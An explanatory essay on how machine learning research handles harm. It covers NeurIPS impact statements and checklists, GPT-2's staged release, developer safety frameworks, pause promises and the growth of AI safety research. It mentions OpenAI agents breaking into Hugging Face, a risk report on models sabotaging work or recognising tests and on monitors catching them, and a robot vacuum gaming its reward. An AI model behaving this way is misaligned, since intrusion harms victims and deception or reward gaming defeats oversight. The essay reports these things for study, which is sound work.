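NeurIPS adopted the idea of disclosure two years later. In 2020, it required every submitted paper to include a statement on the work's ethical aspects and future consequences for society, good and bad. The statement did not count towards the page limit. Authors whose work was very theoretical or general could write that a statement was not applicable.

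The official instructions were a few sentences long. NeurIPS also linked to the 2018 proposal, two unofficial guides and an earlier paper with a similar passage. According to the program chairs, about 9% of submissions had no statement, and most of the others had one of about 100 words. Accepted papers had to include a statement in the final version, even if the submission had none.

In a separate procedure, reviewers could flag a paper that might be unethical, and a team of ethics reviewers then examined it. NeurIPS told authors that it would not reject a paper solely because of its impact statement, but that it might reject one on ethical grounds. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) points out that this could confuse authors. The two rules are compatible, since a paper can be objectionable however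 good its statement is, but an author could reasonably fear that describing a misuse in detail would get the paper flagged.

### The consequences authors named

Nanayakkara and colleagues put the 1,899 accepted papers in random order and read their statements, stopping after 300 because new ones added little. One of them sorted passages into themes as she read, and all three met regularly to check the grouping.

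| Theme | Share of the 300 statements |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | 30% |
| Bias and fairness | 24% |
| Robustness and reliability | 21.3% |
| Privacy | 19.3% |
| Working in more settings (generalisability) | 15.3% |
| Accuracy | 12.7% |
| Interpretability | 10.3% |
| Environment | 10% |
| Jobs and work | 6.3% |
| Media and misinformation | 6% |

These figures show which subjects authors mentioned, whether as harms or benefits, so an author who mentioned privacy may have meant that the method protected it. Several of the themes, including the most common one, are also technical qualities that machine learning researchers already valued, and many authors never explained how a faster or more accurate method would help anyone.

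Nearly two-thirds of the statements (64.3%) mentioned who might feel the effects, though often only by naming a field such as healthcare. About a tenth mentioned when the effects might arrive, seldom more precisely than "immediate" or "long-term". In 24% of the statements, authors recommended ways to prevent harm and indicated who should act, such as the companies using the method, other researchers or lawmakers. Another 7.3% included recommendations without assigning them to anyone.

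The statements varied enormously in quality. One paper, which presented an algorithm for planning the work of community health workers, said that the algorithm could handle thousands of cases at once, far more than a person could, and that this might encourage health services to replace the workers with automated calls or texts. It added that a worker's mistake in entering data could lead to a wrong recommendation. Another paper stated: "Our work does not have any negative societal impacts". A health service could use the first statement to decide what to check before buying the software, but the second gives a reader no way to tell how much thought its authors had given the question.

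Many statements fell between these two. In one, the authors listed the benefits of their method and ended by noting that armies might use it, as they might use any method of its kind. That is true, but readers could not tell from it whether this method made military use easier.

### How long the statements were

*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) covers every statement from the 1,898 papers that remained after one was taken off the conference website. The statements averaged 169 words, and half had 138 or fewer. The shortest was "Not applicable". The longest, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on its language model GPT-3. That paper won one of the conference's best paper awards, and some of its many authors had worked mainly on misuse, fairness and energy use.

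Ashurst and colleagues also counted how many authors had effectively declined to write a statement. They assumed anything over 60 words was a real attempt and read the 361 shorter statements by hand. They classed 185 papers, or about 10%, as opting out, including 45 of the 74 whose statements they found ambiguous. Counting all the ambiguous statements as opt-outs would have made the share about 11%, and counting none would have made it about 7%. Their judgement therefore affected the result only a little, and much less than the papers' subject matter did.

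| Main subject of the paper | Authors who opted out | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | 25% | 117 words |
| Optimisation | 24% | 118 words |
| Applications | 2% | 203 words |
| Social aspects of machine learning | 1% | 211 words |

Ashurst and colleagues counted synonyms to see whether authors emphasised the positive. The average statement had 4.6 words meaning "positive" and 3.6 meaning "negative", and 1.3 meaning "strength" and 0.6 meaning "limitation". They call this a crude measure, partly because it misses benefits that authors imply without using such words. For example, an author who writes that a method could help hospitals is probably describing a benefit. The true imbalance may therefore be larger.

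About 80% of the statements had at least one word meaning "negative". Before the rule, almost none of the highly cited papers that Birhane and colleagues read mentioned possible harm. The first figure comes from a word count and the second from a close reading, but the gap is so large that the rule must have made many more authors write about harm.

It is less clear how much thought authors gave to their statements. Ashurst and colleagues cite Abuhamad and Rheault's survey of 50 researchers, most of whom had submitted a paper to NeurIPS that year. The vast majority had spent less than two hours on the statement, and just under half had spent less than one. Many were indifferent to the requirement or saw it as a burden, although some who supported it said that thinking the question through had been the most valuable part.

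### From statement to checklist

NeurIPS dropped the compulsory statement after one year. The 2021 chairs had surveyed authors and concluded that they wanted more guidance and more freedom in discussing the effects of their work. The chairs introduced a checklist on responsible research, which included the question "Did you discuss any potential negative societal impacts of your work?" Authors could put that discussion anywhere in the paper.

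The new question was more direct than the old instruction, because authors could no longer answer it by describing only benefits. But the discussion now counted towards the page limit. The conference allowed an extra page to make up for this, but authors could use it for something else. As before 2020, discussing harm therefore left less room to report experiments. The change also made it harder to study what authors wrote about harm, because their comments were no longer under one heading.

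NeurIPS still uses a checklist in 2026. Authors answer each question with "yes", "no" or "not applicable" and add a short justification. The version printed with *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (Dening, Kavak and colleagues, 2026) has 16 questions. Many are about good scientific practice, such as whether the paper reports margins of error and how much computing power the experiments used. These questions bear most directly on harm:

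| Subject | What authors have to answer |
|---|---|
| Code of ethics | Does the research follow the NeurIPS code in every respect? |
| Broader impacts | Does the paper discuss both positive and negative effects on society? |
| Safeguards | Does it describe safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse? |
| Paid workers and participants | Does it give their instructions and pay? |
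| Approval | Does it describe risks to participants and say whether an ethics board approved the study? |

Under the guidance on broader impacts, authors should consider harms that could arise when the technology works as intended, when it gives wrong results, and when somebody misuses it. Authors who improve image generators should mention that people could use them to make deepfakes, but those who propose a general method for training neural networks need not mention that it might help somebody train such a generator faster.

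NeurIPS rejects papers without review if authors leave out the checklist, but they can still answer it briefly. Dening and colleagues compared methods for predicting the time until an event such as a patient's death. They answered "not applicable" on broader impacts because they saw no obvious or direct link between their comparison and any harm. This fits the guidance on general research. Yet they could have discussed their finding that a common test can make a model's predicted probabilities look more reliable than they are when the outcome is unknown for many people in a dataset. A hospital that trusted the test might rely on bad predictions, so a warning about it is a possible benefit of the paper.

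### How reviewers deal with ethics in 2026

The NeurIPS code of ethics gives reviewers specific rules to check. For example, researchers must pay crowdworkers at least the local minimum wage. They must also stop using datasets that the creators have withdrawn, except to audit or criticise them, a rule that would cover Tiny Images.

If reviewers or area chairs suspect a violation, they flag the paper, and an ethics committee comments on it. The authors can read the comments and reply, and the ordinary reviewers take both into account. Ethics reviewers cannot reject a paper, but ordinary reviewers can lower its score. Under the scoring guide, a paper that deserves a 5 or 6 has no unaddressed ethical considerations, and having them is one example of a reason for a 1. The word "unaddressed" lets authors satisfy a reviewer by discussing a problem they have not solved.

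The penalties for breaking the code can be severe. NeurIPS may withdraw a paper's status as a publication, even after the conference, and inform the authors' employers. But an author who gives a thin answer about broader impacts has little reason to fear penalties for violating the code.

### Rules at other conferences

*Supporting Industry Computing Researchers* (Deng, Barocas and Vaughan, 2024) reports that ICML and conferences on computer vision and language processing introduced similar requirements. In 2024 the organisers of the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency encouraged authors to add a statement on adverse effects, arguing that people who study the ethics of computing should consider the harm their own work might do.

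Language-processing conferences began by inviting authors to discuss ethics. *Advancing ethics review practices in AI research* (Srikumar, Finlay and colleagues, 2022) describes how NAACL and EMNLP did this in 2021, through an added section on ethical considerations. ACL Rolling Review, which handles peer review for several conferences in the field, uses a responsible research checklist. Authors in this field may find discussing ethics easier because their systems often read or write ordinary people's words. At NeurIPS in 2020, impact statements in language-processing papers averaged 223 words, excluding the GPT-3 paper, compared with 166 in computer vision.

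ICLR asked less of its authors, who had to read and acknowledge a code of ethics but did not have to discuss ethics in the paper unless it was necessary. Reviewers could flag a paper that seemed to break the code.

In December 2022 Srikumar and colleagues noted that NeurIPS, known mainly for methods and theory, had reviewed papers for ethics since 2020, while the top computer vision conferences had yet to start. This was even though outside critics had found some of the clearest harm in face recognition, which relies on computer vision. Srikumar and colleagues recommended that conferences new to ethics review make it voluntary at first, so that authors could practise without a reason to game the process. However, researchers with the most to hide can opt out of a voluntary review.

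### A longer template, tried in industry

In the summer of 2023, Deng and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers with experience across 12 technology companies to learn what would help researchers do better. They worked with these researchers and 16 experts on a form for assessing the effects of a research project. The seventh version had 16 questions, which started with the intended uses of the work and the people it might affect, then covered possible harm from intended use, accidental misuse and deliberate abuse, and ended with what researchers could do about that harm.

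Fifteen research interns at one large American company then spent a week trying the form on their own projects. They took between 25 and 150 minutes, and 81 on average. All but one thought it could help them draft an impact statement for a paper, and 12 said it had convinced them, or convinced them further, that they should consider possible harm. One intern, who was building a tool for blind people, had assumed that such a project could do no harm. After filling in the form, the intern found unintended consequences and planned to change the design.

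All 15 would recommend the form to other researchers, but eight did not agree that they would use it again themselves. Several found it too long. One said it would be worth doing if the team discussed the answers in a meeting, but that they might not do it voluntarily on top of other work.

The trial is encouraging but weak evidence. The interns had volunteered, nobody filled in a shorter form for comparison, and Deng and colleagues did not judge the quality of the answers because the projects were still confidential. They therefore measured whether the interns found the form useful, and it is easier to make a form that interns find useful than one that prevents harm.

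### Objections to the rules

Theorists object that they cannot foresee what others will do with a proof. Hecht and colleagues had already answered that authors who promise benefits are predicting the future, so they can predict harm too. This argument is weaker in machine learning, where most of the papers that Birhane and colleagues read did not mention any social need. The 2020 statements offer a better answer. Three-quarters of theory papers included some kind of statement, even though authors could opt out. In 27 of the 300 sampled statements, authors gave the theoretical nature of their work as a reason to expect no foreseeable, negative or ethical consequences. In 30, they called their work theoretical but still described possible or indirect consequences.

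The theorists are still partly right. An intern working on the theory of reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error, found that most of the questions about impact did not apply. When work is that general, writing "not applicable" is probably more honest than inventing a scenario.

Others complain that the rules produce boilerplate, stock text that authors paste in to satisfy a requirement. Hecht and colleagues expected this but thought it would still be better than silence. In 2020 almost a fifth of the statements had 60 words or fewer, and some authors copied the sentence that NeurIPS had suggested for work without foreseeable consequences. Boilerplate could be worse than silence if readers take it as a sign that somebody checked for harms.

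Authors seem to try harder when somebody important will read their assessments. One expert told Deng and colleagues that assessments at the expert's organisation improved drastically once researchers knew that managers and some top executives would see them. This is one person's impression, but Ashurst and colleagues similarly concluded that the 2020 rule gave authors few incentives to make an effort.

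The evidence strongly supports the complaint that reflection comes too late. Of the 25 researchers whom Deng and colleagues interviewed, 16 said they started thinking about the impact statement only close to the paper deadline. By then the experiments are over, and it is easier to describe a harm than to avoid it. In 2020 this was partly because NeurIPS announced the rule when many projects were already well advanced. But the interviews took place three years later, when researchers had had plenty of warning. Conference reviewers cannot fix this, because they see only finished work. Stanford University tried an earlier check, requiring AI researchers who apply for certain funding to identify risks to society and explain how the project's design will reduce them.

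Researchers also worry that they lack the training to judge such matters. All but two of the 25 interviewees confused harm to society with other duties, such as reporting results honestly or protecting the people who take part in a study. Even specialists in responsible AI made this mistake. Asked about harm from their work, one researcher described protecting the privacy of study participants, then realised during the conversation that their whole team had been confusing the two. Abuhamad and Rheault found that 16% of the authors they surveyed had sought outside support for their statement. NeurIPS has specialists to examine flagged papers, but an ordinary reviewer or area chair usually has to notice the problem first. The studies of 2020 did not test how often they miss one.

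### How often ethics changed the outcome

In 2021 Nanayakkara and colleagues wrote that official information about rejections on ethical grounds was limited, and the 2026 handbook gives no figures for them. Srikumar and colleagues report that some researchers feared ethics review would restrict open scientific inquiry. Regularly published figures on flagged and rejected papers would help show whether they were right.

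Even with a full count, it would be hard to tell whether the review had worked. If the chairs rejected only a few papers, there might have been few seriously unethical submissions, or reviewers might have failed to notice them. Some authors may have dealt with the problem after a reviewer raised it, and others may have sent a risky paper to a conference with looser rules.

Papers that authors changed are harder to count than papers a conference rejected, because researchers can redesign or abandon a project long before reviewers see it. Nanayakkara and colleagues could not tell whether writing a statement had led anyone to choose a different project. They suggested interviewing authors and comparing statements over several years.

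In companies, a conference's questions may also come too late to affect the product. One researcher told Deng and colleagues about an AI model that wrote descriptions of images. By the time the research team published a paper on the model's limitations, the product team had built it into new features to meet a quarterly target. Another researcher had worried that people, especially those under 18, might misuse a face-swapping program, but kept quiet because the manager was so excited about it. NeurIPS could ask both researchers about harm when they submitted their papers, but it had no say over what their employers released.

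## How developers came to weigh harm before release

For most of the 2010s, machine learning researchers expected each other to publish their code, data and trained models with their papers. Companies did not do this with every product, but researchers gave less weight to results that nobody could reproduce. Few people asked whether someone might use a model to cause harm.

Science gained a great deal from this openness. Other researchers could check a claim by running the program, and a student with one computer could build on a model that had taken a company weeks to train. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a Stanford University report, gives the example of M-BERT, a model trained on many languages that people can adapt to languages with too little text for a model of their own. Openness also helped people looking for harm. Prabhu and Birhane found the slurs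 in Tiny Images because anyone could download it, while Buolamwini and Gebru had to study commercial face-analysis programs without seeing their code or training data.

### GPT-2 in four steps

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. It had trained four versions with different numbers of parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. OpenAI broke with custom by publishing only the smallest version, without the training data. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that OpenAI feared people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others in emails or automate abuse on social media. OpenAI released those versions over the next nine months.

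| 2019 | What OpenAI released |
|---|---|
| February | The model with 124 million parameters |
| May | The model with 355 million, and samples of text from all four |
| August | The model with 774 million, and a first report on misuse |
| November | The full model, with 1.5 billion |

Larger models usually wrote better, so OpenAI could study how people used a small one before deciding whether to release a larger one. It also gave outside researchers early access under a legal agreement. A team at Cornell University tested how susceptible people were to machine-written disinformation, and one at the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists could use the model. Groups at the universities of Oregon and Texas studied its biases and ways to detect its output.

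OpenAI monitored websites and anonymous forums where people had organised disinformation or hate campaigns. It found discussion of misusing GPT-2, but no direct misuse, no clear sharing of malicious code and only a few explicit plans. The people discussing misuse did not seem to know enough about machine learning to do much damage, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. This monitoring could not detect what skilled groups did in private, and Solaiman and colleagues knew that several governments had experimented with language models.

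Many researchers disliked the decision. They accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to get publicity, and complained that the company, despite its name, had made its work harder to check. OpenAI replied that it was unsure how great the risk was, and that the field needed to practise making such decisions before a really dangerous model arrived.

The critics were partly right about publicity. Solaiman and colleagues themselves thought that media attention to the announcement had caused the talk of misuse, so the warning had to some extent publicized the danger. A group at Brown University also built and published a similar model, partly to show that others could. It is hard to know whether the delay prevented any harm, because there would have been little misuse whether the delay worked or the danger was exaggerated. The danger was more likely exaggerated, since OpenAI also saw little misuse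 of the versions it had already released.

The case had a clearer effect on other developers, who took precautions that no rule required. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released their own text generator, GROVER, in stages. Salesforce published an analysis of social effects with its model, and Hugging Face held some models back. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had announced that he would publish a copy of GPT-2 but changed his mind after talking to other researchers.

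### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

Computer security offers the best argument for publishing anyway. As the Montreal AI Ethics Institute pointed out in 2020, cryptographers share their designs so that as many people as possible can look for weaknesses. The owner of a flawed system can then repair it. This works when defenders can use the information as quickly as attackers can, but no patch can protect newspaper readers from convincing fake articles. Publication still helps defenders a little, because they can train detectors on a model's output. OpenAI released its samples partly for this purpose in May 2019, while it was still withholding two of the models.

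The balance also depends on the attackers' skill. A state-backed group can probably build its own model, and an amateur may be unable to use even a free one. Publication makes the most difference to people in between, and an easy interface may help them more than the model itself. Solaiman and colleagues compared this to the DeepFakes app, which let people without technical skill make fake videos.

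Timing also matters, because delaying publication is of little use once somebody else has built the same thing. OpenAI conceded that it could no longer rely on secrecy after describing GPT-2 and releasing the small version. Publication is also hard to reverse, because a company can add a filter to its own website but not to copies on other people's computers. In 2022 Stability AI let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on a website and planned to publish the weights, the parameters needed to run a copy, later. The weights leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

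Several groups proposed norms for such decisions. In May 2020 the Montreal AI Ethics Institute held two workshops with the Partnership on AI, which was already in talks with OpenAI about publication. The workshops led to proposals that, before starting a project, researchers publish the results and social effects they expected, much as psychologists preregister their hypotheses. Reviewers would hold riskier papers to a higher standard, perhaps with help from expert panels, and somebody would keep a record of papers rejected as too dangerous.

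The Stanford report proposed a neutral "staged release board" to choose who could test a model early. Testers chosen by the developer may worry about losing access if they report something unflattering. The big developers instead kept these decisions for themselves, but began to write down how they made them.

### From model cards to safety frameworks

As companies began to sell chatbots with filters and other safeguards around the model, they expanded the model cards introduced in 2019 into system cards, which cover the whole product's tests, risks and safeguards. They also hired outsiders to attack models before launch, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

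A system card usually describes a model the developer has already decided to release. Frontier safety frameworks are meant to influence that decision. In them, developers publish in advance which capabilities would be dangerous and what safeguards those capabilities would require. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December. Google DeepMind and Meta wrote similar documents. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that laws in California, New York and the European Union built on these frameworks.

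For example, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, includes a threshold for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. For such models, Anthropic promises to filter out dangerous answers, exempt only trusted users from the filters, reward people who find ways around them, and protect the model's weights from theft.

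Anthropic also has to publish a report on its models' overall risk every three to six months. Its *Risk Report* (2026) from August sets out part of its case as numbered claims, which a critic can attack separately. For example, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to sabotage its work because they are bad at acting secretly, it knows of no misbehaviour likely to do great harm, and monitoring would probably catch what it has missed. The report also lists its own weaknesses, including that models may recognise a test more often than Anthropic believes. In one section, Claude, the company's own model, reviews the argument.

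### How OpenAI decided about Astra

OpenAI's treatment of a model called Astra in 2026 shows how a framework can affect a release. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI tests each new model for a few capabilities that could lead to severe harm, including hacking. A model reaches the top level for hacking, called Critical, if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

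In early August, OpenAI's model Astra performed so well in preliminary tests that the company could not rule out the Critical level of cyber capabilities. OpenAI paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, such as using isolated test environments and encrypting the model's weights, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It also planned to have government agencies and independent safety organisations test the model before release.

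On 18 August the work was still on hold while staff moved it to more secure systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* describes a new monitoring system meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the monitoring had a computing overhead of about 20%. After more tests, OpenAI concluded on 1 September that Astra did meet the threshold, the first of its models to do so. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* sets out the stronger safeguards this required.

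A Critical rating therefore made release slower and more expensive but did not prevent it. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra for safety reasons, but by December its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was one of the strongest models available to the public. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and another before customers get it. An internal advisory group may examine these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

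Pausing the work and paying for the monitoring are evidence that OpenAI accepted delay and expense for the sake of caution. But it acted only weeks after other OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, and *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both the break-in and the Astra tests as reasons for tightening the company's safeguards. Without the break-in, the same test results might have led to a shorter pause. OpenAI also began rewriting the framework just as a model approached Critical, the framework's highest level. That may have been sensible, because nobody had applied the Critical rules before, but it meant OpenAI was revising the rules while deciding how to apply them.

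### What developers promise about stopping

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next danger level. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still describes the policy as a commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

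In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this promise. It now separates what it will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it does not commit itself to the industry-wide recommendations unless others follow them too. The company reasons that if it paused while others went ahead, the least careful developers would set the pace and it could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic now promises to take account of its competitors in three situations:

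| Situation | Promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and clearly no competitor will soon | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Match or exceed their safeguards, and delay if necessary |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

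None of these promises applies when a careless competitor is close behind, which is the most dangerous situation in the 2013 race model. Anthropic also says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but it would decide when to do so.

A "highly capable" model crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. The company considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI's contribution to research plausibly doubles the pace of progress and seems likely to speed it up further. Doubling the pace means making two years' normal progress in one. For example, if computing power and the efficiency of training methods each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold, and at double the pace it would be 81-fold (9 × 9).

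In August Anthropic estimated that progress had sped up by a factor of less than two. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the models in use in July was low, but thought Anthropic might already have crossed the threshold by then. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the unpublished version of Anthropic's report. Most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold.

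On 10 November Anthropic declared in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold, based on the models and pace it expected rather than its current models. Under the policy, it now plans to log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for sabotage, to try unusual ways of protecting its systems from the best-equipped attackers, and to have outsiders review its risk reports. It does not have to stop training, but at the end of the month it voluntarily postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, not because of a specific incident.

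OpenAI's framework addresses competitors more directly. OpenAI promises to delay a model or add safeguards if the risk is unacceptable, but says "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (Fortune, 2025). According to The Decoder, the adjustment must not raise overall risk. That condition may be easy to meet, because if a dangerous model is already available, OpenAI could argue that a second one adds little risk. Each later developer could make the same argument about its own model.

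### A developer that gave up a capability

Moonshot, a Chinese company, accepted some loss of capability when it released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026. It had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to make misuse harder. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026).

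The previous model had scored only 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement and still released a model far better at hacking than its predecessor. But the precaution suited a model whose weights Moonshot published on 4 November, because people who download a model can switch off its filters, whereas adding knowledge it never learned takes further training. The choice also made the model less useful to customers who want to find flaws in their own software, since they need much the same skills as attackers. Kimi K3.1 Pro still led models with public weights on one independent index in early December, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

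### Developers as their own judges

At Anthropic, the chief executive and an officer responsible for the policy decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and a separate trust must also approve it when the argument relies heavily on competitors' models being just as risky. GovAI points out that the company's new risk reports still rely on self-reporting. An assessor inside a company can also lose influence. In August 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) described a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained.

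Anthropic has responded by letting more people see the evidence. At least 200 employees receive the full risk report, and staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously. The company must obtain an outside review when a report covers highly capable models and the public version omits information that readers need to judge the risk. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic and should not depend on companies like it for their income. These rules address part of the problem that the Stanford report wanted its board to solve. Anthropic has also begun to let outside evaluators work inside the company.

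METR's review shows that this can work, since METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about whether Anthropic might have crossed a threshold. But Anthropic was allowed to remove non-public information from the review, and METR could disclose only that Anthropic had done so and whether the removed material mattered to METR's conclusions. Zinner notes that the withheld information included forecasts for future models. Outsiders therefore cannot check Anthropic's declaration of 10 November, which rested on what it expected from such models. Anthropic says the details could help other developers move faster, which is a plausible reason for withholding them.

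Anthropic has also published some of its own failures. In October 2024 it reported that it had completed one round of tests three days late and had left basic techniques out of some others, so it might have underestimated its models' capabilities (Anthropic, 2026). The company judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, and then extended the interval between tests from three months to six.

### Promises that a company can change

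thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a newsletter post from April 2026, argues that Anthropic broke promises on which other people had relied, and so made it harder for developers and governments to trust each other. Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy, but many people had understood it as a firm commitment. The post also gives the company credit for announcing the change before it had to choose between the promise and its business. GovAI worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

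Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the new version at Anthropic, thinks the rigid commitments were a mistake and that ambitious public goals work better. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the company's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues more broadly that a careful company near the front can start a "Race to the Top" because others copy practices that attract staff and customers. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then nearly always become more interested in it.

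The frameworks partly support Amodei's view, since other developers adopted them after Anthropic did. Amodei also mentions decisions that cost his company money. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic held back its model Mythos for four months and turned away firms under Chinese control. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (thezvi) discusses an opposing list by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, which includes deals for $500 billion of computing power and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. The two lists are compatible, because a company can make real sacrifices for safety and still speed up the race. Amodei acknowledges that being ahead accelerates the field.

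### Harms too small for a framework

Frameworks leave out most of the harms that researchers had learned to look for from public failures. OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If a biased model wrongly refused loans to 100,000 people and each lost $5,000, the total would be $500 million, hundreds of times below the damage threshold. Developers answer that they deal with such problems elsewhere. Anthropic, for example, has a usage policy and a research programme on social effects, and wants to keep its framework focused on catastrophes. That is a reasonable way to divide the work, but the company has published no threshold at which it must act on harms outside the framework.

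Future of Being Human's *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence* compares the documents of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta from 2023 to 2026. It finds that risks are more likely to stay in a company's own framework if they are severe, easy to measure and audit, and easy to address without losing ground to competitors. OpenAI's first framework covered hacking, weapons and persuasion, meaning the use of models to change people's beliefs. The company removed persuasion in April 2025 because it did not fit the definition of severe harm, and left it to usage rules and investigations of misuse.

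In May 2026 OpenAI returned to much the same risk, now called "harmful manipulation", in its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), a separate document published to meet Californian and European requirements. Those requirements probably explain the return better than a new assessment by the company, since there is little evidence that manipulation had become more likely in the year between. OpenAI describes its work on this risk as exploratory and less developed than its work on the others.

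## How safety became a recognised research specialty

AI developers now employ people whose whole job is to find out how a model could cause harm. Around 2010 hardly anyone could have made a career of this, and a computer scientist who worried aloud about machines escaping human control risked looking like a crank.

In 2008 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) asked a panel of leading researchers to consider the long-term effects of their work. Horvitz and Selman (2009) reported in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* that the panel was sceptical about an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design ever more intelligent computers, and about any large-scale loss of control. One subgroup suggested explaining to the public how unlikely such outcomes were.

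The panel had some reason to be relaxed. AI researchers found progress disappointingly slow, so there seemed to be plenty of time. The warnings came mostly from futurists and science fiction writers, and some panellists thought "intelligence explosion" still needed a proper definition. But the panel wanted more research on how to check what complex systems might do, which is close to what safety researchers later worked on.

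Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, proposed the name "AI safety engineering" in 2010. According to *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (2016), which he co-wrote, people at first regarded the field as science fiction or pseudoscience. David Krueger of the University of Montreal says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that most academics saw it as "very fringe" until quite recently. Naomi Saphra of Harvard compares their suspicion to what people feel towards somebody trying to recruit them to a religion. Yudkowsky drew many newcomers to the subject with a long piece of Harry Potter fan fiction, which probably didn't help its reputation among academics.

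Andrew Ng, then Baidu's chief scientist, compared worrying about killer robots to "worrying about overpopulation on Mars", as Higginbotham (2016) reported in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, though he did expect robots to take jobs. In HuffPost's *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains*, he complained that fear of evil AI was already leading policymakers to spend resources on "a phantom".

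By then other researchers had begun to change their minds. In his slides *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman, the panel's co-chair, describes a shift among "a good fraction" of AI researchers about five years after the panel met. The main reason he gives is that machines were finally starting to see and hear. The neural networks that won the ImageNet contest therefore also made the old warnings seem less remote.

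### An open letter with money behind it

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, held a conference in Puerto Rico and published an open letter that more than 8,000 people signed. The letter's research agenda, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), begins with subjects that few people would call fringe, such as unemployment, privacy, autonomous weapons and liability for self-driving car crashes.

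The technical part covers how to prove that a system meets its specification, how to check that the specification was right, how to keep attackers out and how to keep people in control. In one example, an engineer rewards a robot vacuum cleaner for the amount of dirt it picks up. The robot can collect the most dirt by repeatedly emptying its container onto the floor and cleaning up the same dirt, which meets its specification but leaves the floor dirty.

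Russell and colleagues only then turn to machines that might surpass people at most mental tasks. They compare research on this to home insurance, which is worth buying even though most houses never burn down. They also recall that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction. The insurance argument justifies a modest investment, but it does not show that the risk is large or deserves priority over others. Asking for so little probably helped the letter win support from people who disagreed about superintelligence.

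Elon Musk then gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million. Almost 300 teams applied for grants, according to Engadget's *Elon Musk-backed project grants $7 million to AI researchers* (2015). The institute chose 37 of them to share roughly $7 million from Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation (Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*). Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, and a Cambridge centre won £1 million between them, according to the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015). Fortune (2015) still called the grants an example of Musk's "far-out projects". But professors could now apply for money to study the subject and use it to pay students.

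New institutions followed. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) lists the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Russell founded at Berkeley in August 2016, and the AI Now Institute, which opened in November 2017 to study AI's effects on society. Several thousand AI researchers signed the principles from a 2017 conference at Asilomar, California, including a promise not to cut corners on safety in a race.

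### Five problems that researchers could test

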